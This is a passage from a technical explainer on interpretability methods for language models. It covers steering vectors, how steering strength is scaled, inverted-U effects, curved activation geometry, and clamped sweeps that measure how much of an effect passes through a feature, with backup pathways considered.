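Zhou and colleagues also looked for an error signal in the same vectors. People and language models usually show stronger priming after a surprising combination, such as a verb that strongly favours one order appearing in the other. Let s be 1 if the earlier sentences used "to" and 0 if they didn't. The error is then

e = b − s

Zhou and colleagues could predict this error from the vectors, and editing the error in the vectors changed the model's later word order roughly as an error signal should. But the unedited vectors didn't produce stronger priming after surprising combinations. The researchers conclude that the vectors contain the error signal but that the model doesn't use it when the vectors are added.

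Much of the effect of editing the error could come from changing what the vector encodes about word order, which is correlated with the error. If the bias b is 0.3, the error e is −0.7 after sentences with "to" and 0.3 after sentences without it, so the sign of the error identifies the word order. If biases were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and both orders were equally common, word order would account for about 95% of the variance in e. Zhou and colleagues mention this overlap as a reason for caution.

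*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) describes a related gap between encoding and use. When someone shared a finished project and wanted it acknowledged, a probe detected this from the activations of Qwen2.5-3B every time, but the model still offered unwanted feedback in 35% of its replies. Steering raised the share of replies that respected the sender's wish from 65% to 98%. Three of the six models showed this gap clearly. Intent still had some effect on the models' replies, since messages that asked for criticism drew feedback 63% to 80% of the time.

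In both studies, steering changed behaviour more than the model's ordinary use of the information did. Successful steering shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but not that they do so in an ordinary run.

### Steering strength has no natural unit

Researchers often report steering strength as a bare coefficient, such as 4 or 10. The same coefficient can produce a large change in one model and a small one in another, because steering directions and activations both vary in length.

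Wu and colleagues show how this can produce a false result. They steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With a fixed coefficient and layer, the probability of the target word rose more in larger models, which made them seem easier to steer. But the size of the added vector ranged from 12% to 27% of that of the activations, with no clear relation to model size.

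They therefore scaled the edit to the activations:

new h = h + c × (length of h) × (direction of length 1)

They also required a Paris direction to raise words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo, a Tokyo direction to do the opposite, and random directions to do neither. They chose the layer and strength on some concepts and scored steering on the rest. Steering then worked in every model, with no significant trend across model sizes. The slope was 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate upward trend is still possible.

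Wu and colleagues say that correcting any one of three choices (the units, the outcome measure, or the fixed layer and strength) removes the trend. This is a weaker reason to distrust the original trend than the unequal edits are. When they corrected the units, layer and strength together, the confidence interval ran from −2.87 to 4.05, which is too wide to exclude much.

Scaling an edit to the length of the activations doesn't guarantee an equal effect either, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. An edit of 10% of that length could be tiny for a feature that normally varies a lot and enormous for one that hardly varies. Measuring the edit against a sweep avoids this problem. An edit "as large as the change from 1,000 to 4,000 mg" means the same thing in any model, even if the number of units differs.

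### When stronger steering does less

With the corrected units, Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering rose, peaked at a low to intermediate strength and then fell. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found the same inverted U in Llama 3.1 8B for most of 50 behaviours, from sounding like a pirate to being manipulative. As the strength increased, the replies became steadily less coherent and relevant. As with the Sokoban agent's plans, the model may still use the feature even if success falls at high strengths.

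Strong steering probably fails because it produces activations unlike any the network normally computes. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of ability as a function of how far steering moves the activations from their usual range. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) turns the same idea into a rule. It chooses the largest strength α for which

distance(h + αv) ≤ limit

where v is the steering direction and the distance is from the typical activations for the target behaviour. The distance allows for the fact that activations vary more in some directions than in others.

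Even a modest edit can push activations outside their usual range if they follow a curve as the quantity increases. Suppose again that they move along the half-circle (cos θ, sin θ), from (1, 0) at the lowest level through (0, 1) at the middle level to (−1, 0) at the highest. Steering in a straight line from the lowest level to the highest passes through (0, 0), which isn't on the half-circle and so doesn't correspond to any level.

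*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found this problem in a network that models images of a car on a hill. When the researchers steered the car's position in a straight line, the decoded image blurred and then the car jumped to its destination. When they followed the curve of the network's activations, the car moved smoothly up the hill. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model, where the steered quantity was the average of a distribution of numbers. Steering in a straight line gave outputs far from the intended distribution, while steering along the curve gave outputs much closer to it.

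A mismatch is therefore weak evidence against encoding until the researcher has tried an edit that follows the curve. The simplest such edit replaces the average activation at 1,000 mg with the average at 4,000 mg, as in the experiment on counting characters, but it also changes anything else that varies with the dose.

### Steering through a correlate

An edit to a dose feature can change behaviour even if the model uses only danger. If the dose and danger directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 0.6 along the dose direction also adds 0.3 along the danger direction. If the original sweep raised the danger reading by 0.6, the edit would have about half the sweep's effect, and the mismatch would reveal a problem. But if the sweep raised the danger reading by only 0.3, the edit would match the sweep's effect, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses the dose.

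Messages that change the danger but not the dose can separate these explanations. Suppose "I gave my cat 500 mg" produces more urgent replies than "I took 500 mg", but the dose feature is the same for both. Then something other than the dose feature must cause the difference in urgency. If changing a danger feature by the amount it differs between the two messages reproduces that difference, danger is the better explanation.

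Successful steering with one direction also doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of training prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well.

Braun notes that steering often has no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others, which an average can hide. An average rise of 0.3 in the rate of urgent replies could mean a rise of 0.8 in half the messages and a fall of 0.2 in the rest. The researcher should therefore compare the effect of the edit with the effect of the dose in each template as well as on average. The direction of an effect can also depend on the setting. For example, the emotion vectors raised Claude's preferences but lowered Llama's.

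### Must a real mechanism have a threshold and a plateau?

Under Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E2 — Graded Response*, researchers should test at least seven steering strengths. The effect should rise steadily with strength, be negligible below some threshold, and level off at a plateau. The reasoning is that random noise has no threshold, and that general damage keeps getting worse while a real mechanism eventually saturates.

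Seven intervention strengths is a sensible minimum, because one or two can't show where an effect starts or begins to fall. Measuring performance on other tasks at each strength is even more useful, because it directly tests whether the intervention damages the model. But a threshold and a plateau are weak evidence of a real mechanism.

The choice of scale alone can create both. Suppose steering adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of a behaviour for each unit of strength, starting from −5:

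| Strength | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.7% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

*Belief Dynamics* found that when models are steered towards personas, the probability hardly moves at first and levels off at the end, although the log-odds form a straight line with no threshold or plateau. The same experiment would therefore pass the criterion if a researcher plotted probabilities but fail it if they plotted log-odds.

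A plateau can also come from the architecture. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. If the added vector is at right angles to the activations and 1, 2, 4 or 8 times as long, its cosine similarity with the resulting sum is 0.71, 0.89, 0.97 or 0.99. Later layers therefore receive almost the same input at the two highest strengths, whatever the direction represents.

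Damage can also produce both a threshold and a plateau. A network may tolerate small disturbances before its performance falls, and once its answers are no better than guesses, they can't get much worse. Conversely, real steering effects often follow an inverted U instead of rising steadily over a wide range.

*Mechanistic Validity* takes this criterion from pharmacology, but a drug's effect needn't have a threshold. When the Hill equation's steepness m is 1, the effect at low concentrations is nearly proportional to the concentration. The criterion's pass condition requires both a threshold and a plateau. Its reporting rule is more reasonable, because it lets researchers say that they found no threshold or plateau and explain why.

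### Two links that may not form a chain

A sweep can show that the dose changes the feature, and steering can show that the feature changes the reply. Together, these results don't prove that the dose changes the reply through the feature, a pathway philosophers call mediation.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example of a hiker to illustrate the problem. A boulder rolls towards the hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking. But the hiker's survival didn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

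In a network, the two links can fail to connect simply because each holds over a different range. Say the dose moves the feature from 0.2 to 0.8, and the reply changes only when the feature goes above 2. The sweep would show a smooth response, and steering by 5 would produce an alarmed reply. Yet the feature would contribute nothing to the effect of the dose, because no dose in the sweep takes it past 2. Using edits no larger than the feature's change in the sweep prevents this mistake.

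Effects can also cancel each other out. The dose might raise both a feature that makes the reply more urgent and one that makes it calmer. Mueller points out that measuring effects on a continuous scale doesn't solve this problem. A component can have almost no overall effect on the output even if it strongly affects a second component that strongly affects the output.

### Repeating the sweep with the feature clamped

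The researcher can measure how much of the effect passes through the feature by repeating the sweep while holding the feature at its value at 1,000 mg. The dose in the message is still higher, and the rest of the network can respond to it.

In the invented sweep, raising the dose from 1,000 to 4,000 mg increased the share of urgent replies from 10% to 90%, a shift of 0.80. Suppose that with the feature clamped, the share rises only from 10% to 30%, a shift of 0.20. The share of the effect that passes through the feature is then

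1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75

The remaining quarter reaches the reply by some other route.

The mediated share depends on the scale. In log-odds, the normal shift is 4.39 and the clamped shift is 1.35, so the share is 1 − 1.35/4.39 = 0.69, compared with 0.75 in probabilities. With 100 sampled replies in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the 0.75 is about 0.13.

Clamping and the matching test measure different things, and comparing them is useful. The table shows how often three invented models would urge emergency help.

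| | Separate contributions | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg, feature as usual | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 mg, feature raised to its 4,000 mg value | 70% | 90% | 10% |
| 4,000 mg, feature clamped to its 1,000 mg value | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| 4,000 mg, feature as usual | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of the dose's effect that raising the feature reproduces | 75% | 100% | 0% |
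| Share of the dose's effect that clamping removes | 75% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose the feature and some other route can each produce the full effect alone. A researcher who only raised the feature would conclude that it explains the whole effect, while one who only clamped it would conclude that it explains none of it. If the effect requires both the feature and the other route, these conclusions are reversed. A single number for the share of the effect that the feature mediates makes sense only when the two tests roughly agree.

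Several details can make a clamped sweep misleading:

- The researcher should hold the feature at its value for the same template at the lowest dose. Zero may be a value it never normally takes.
- The clamp has to cover every token and layer where the network could restore the feature. Otherwise a later layer may simply recompute it from the numeral.
- Clamping a direction also affects every other feature that isn't at right angles to it. If the dose and danger directions overlap, each may seem to carry most of the effect, and their shares can add up to more than 1.
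- The researcher should also clamp random directions along which the activations change as much during the sweep. If that removes a similar share of the effect, the original result isn't specific to the feature.

A clamped sweep can still produce combinations of activations that might never occur in an ordinary run. For example, the rest of the network processes a message about 4,000 mg while one feature keeps its value for 1,000 mg. Also clamping the feature at its value for 2,000 mg, where the mismatch is smaller, would show whether the result depends on an extreme combination.

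### Backup pathways

If clamping removes little of the effect, the feature may still carry the effect in an ordinary run, because another component may take over when the feature is clamped. Some networks contain attention heads that become active only when another head stops working. Mueller compares this to two people throwing rocks at a bottle. The first rock breaks it, but if that rock had been stopped, the second would have broken it instead.

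Suppose clamping the danger feature reduces the dose's effect only from 0.80 to 0.70, which suggests a mediated share of 0.125. The researcher then finds a second feature that rises much more when the first is clamped. If the researcher also holds this backup feature at the value it has at each dose in the ordinary sweep, the effect falls to 0.20 and the share rises to 0.75. The second share measures how much the danger feature contributes without compensation from the backup, whereas the first measures how much of the effect is lost when the backup can compensate.

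Animals can compensate too, though more slowly. When Newsome and colleagues destroyed a small part of MT, the next day the monkeys needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the direction. They recovered within a week of practice, so someone who first tested them then might have concluded that MT didn't matter. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, recovered only partly, and the researchers attribute that recovery to pathways outside MT. A network with fixed weights can't relearn, but a backup can respond within a single run.

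Heinzerling and Inui allowed for such repairs by editing five neighbouring layers at once, which worked better than the other ranges they tried. The CoinRun agent still avoided many buzzsaws after losing its buzzsaw feature, so it probably had other pathways too.

Redundancy is harder to detect when several features are active at once and any one of them would be enough to produce the behaviour, because clamping each one separately would show no effect. Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet demonstrated this kind of redundancy in large language models, where contributions usually add up and so can be detected one at a time. But testing one component at a time would be a poor way to find such cases.

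Mueller recommends activating components as well as removing them, and testing some in combination. Testing every combination isn't practical, since even 100 candidate features form 4,950 pairs. An approach that needs fewer tests is to clamp the feature with the largest effect, search for the next one with the first still clamped, and continue until the dose no longer changes the reply. If the dose still has an effect when all the known features are clamped, the explanation is missing at least one pathway.
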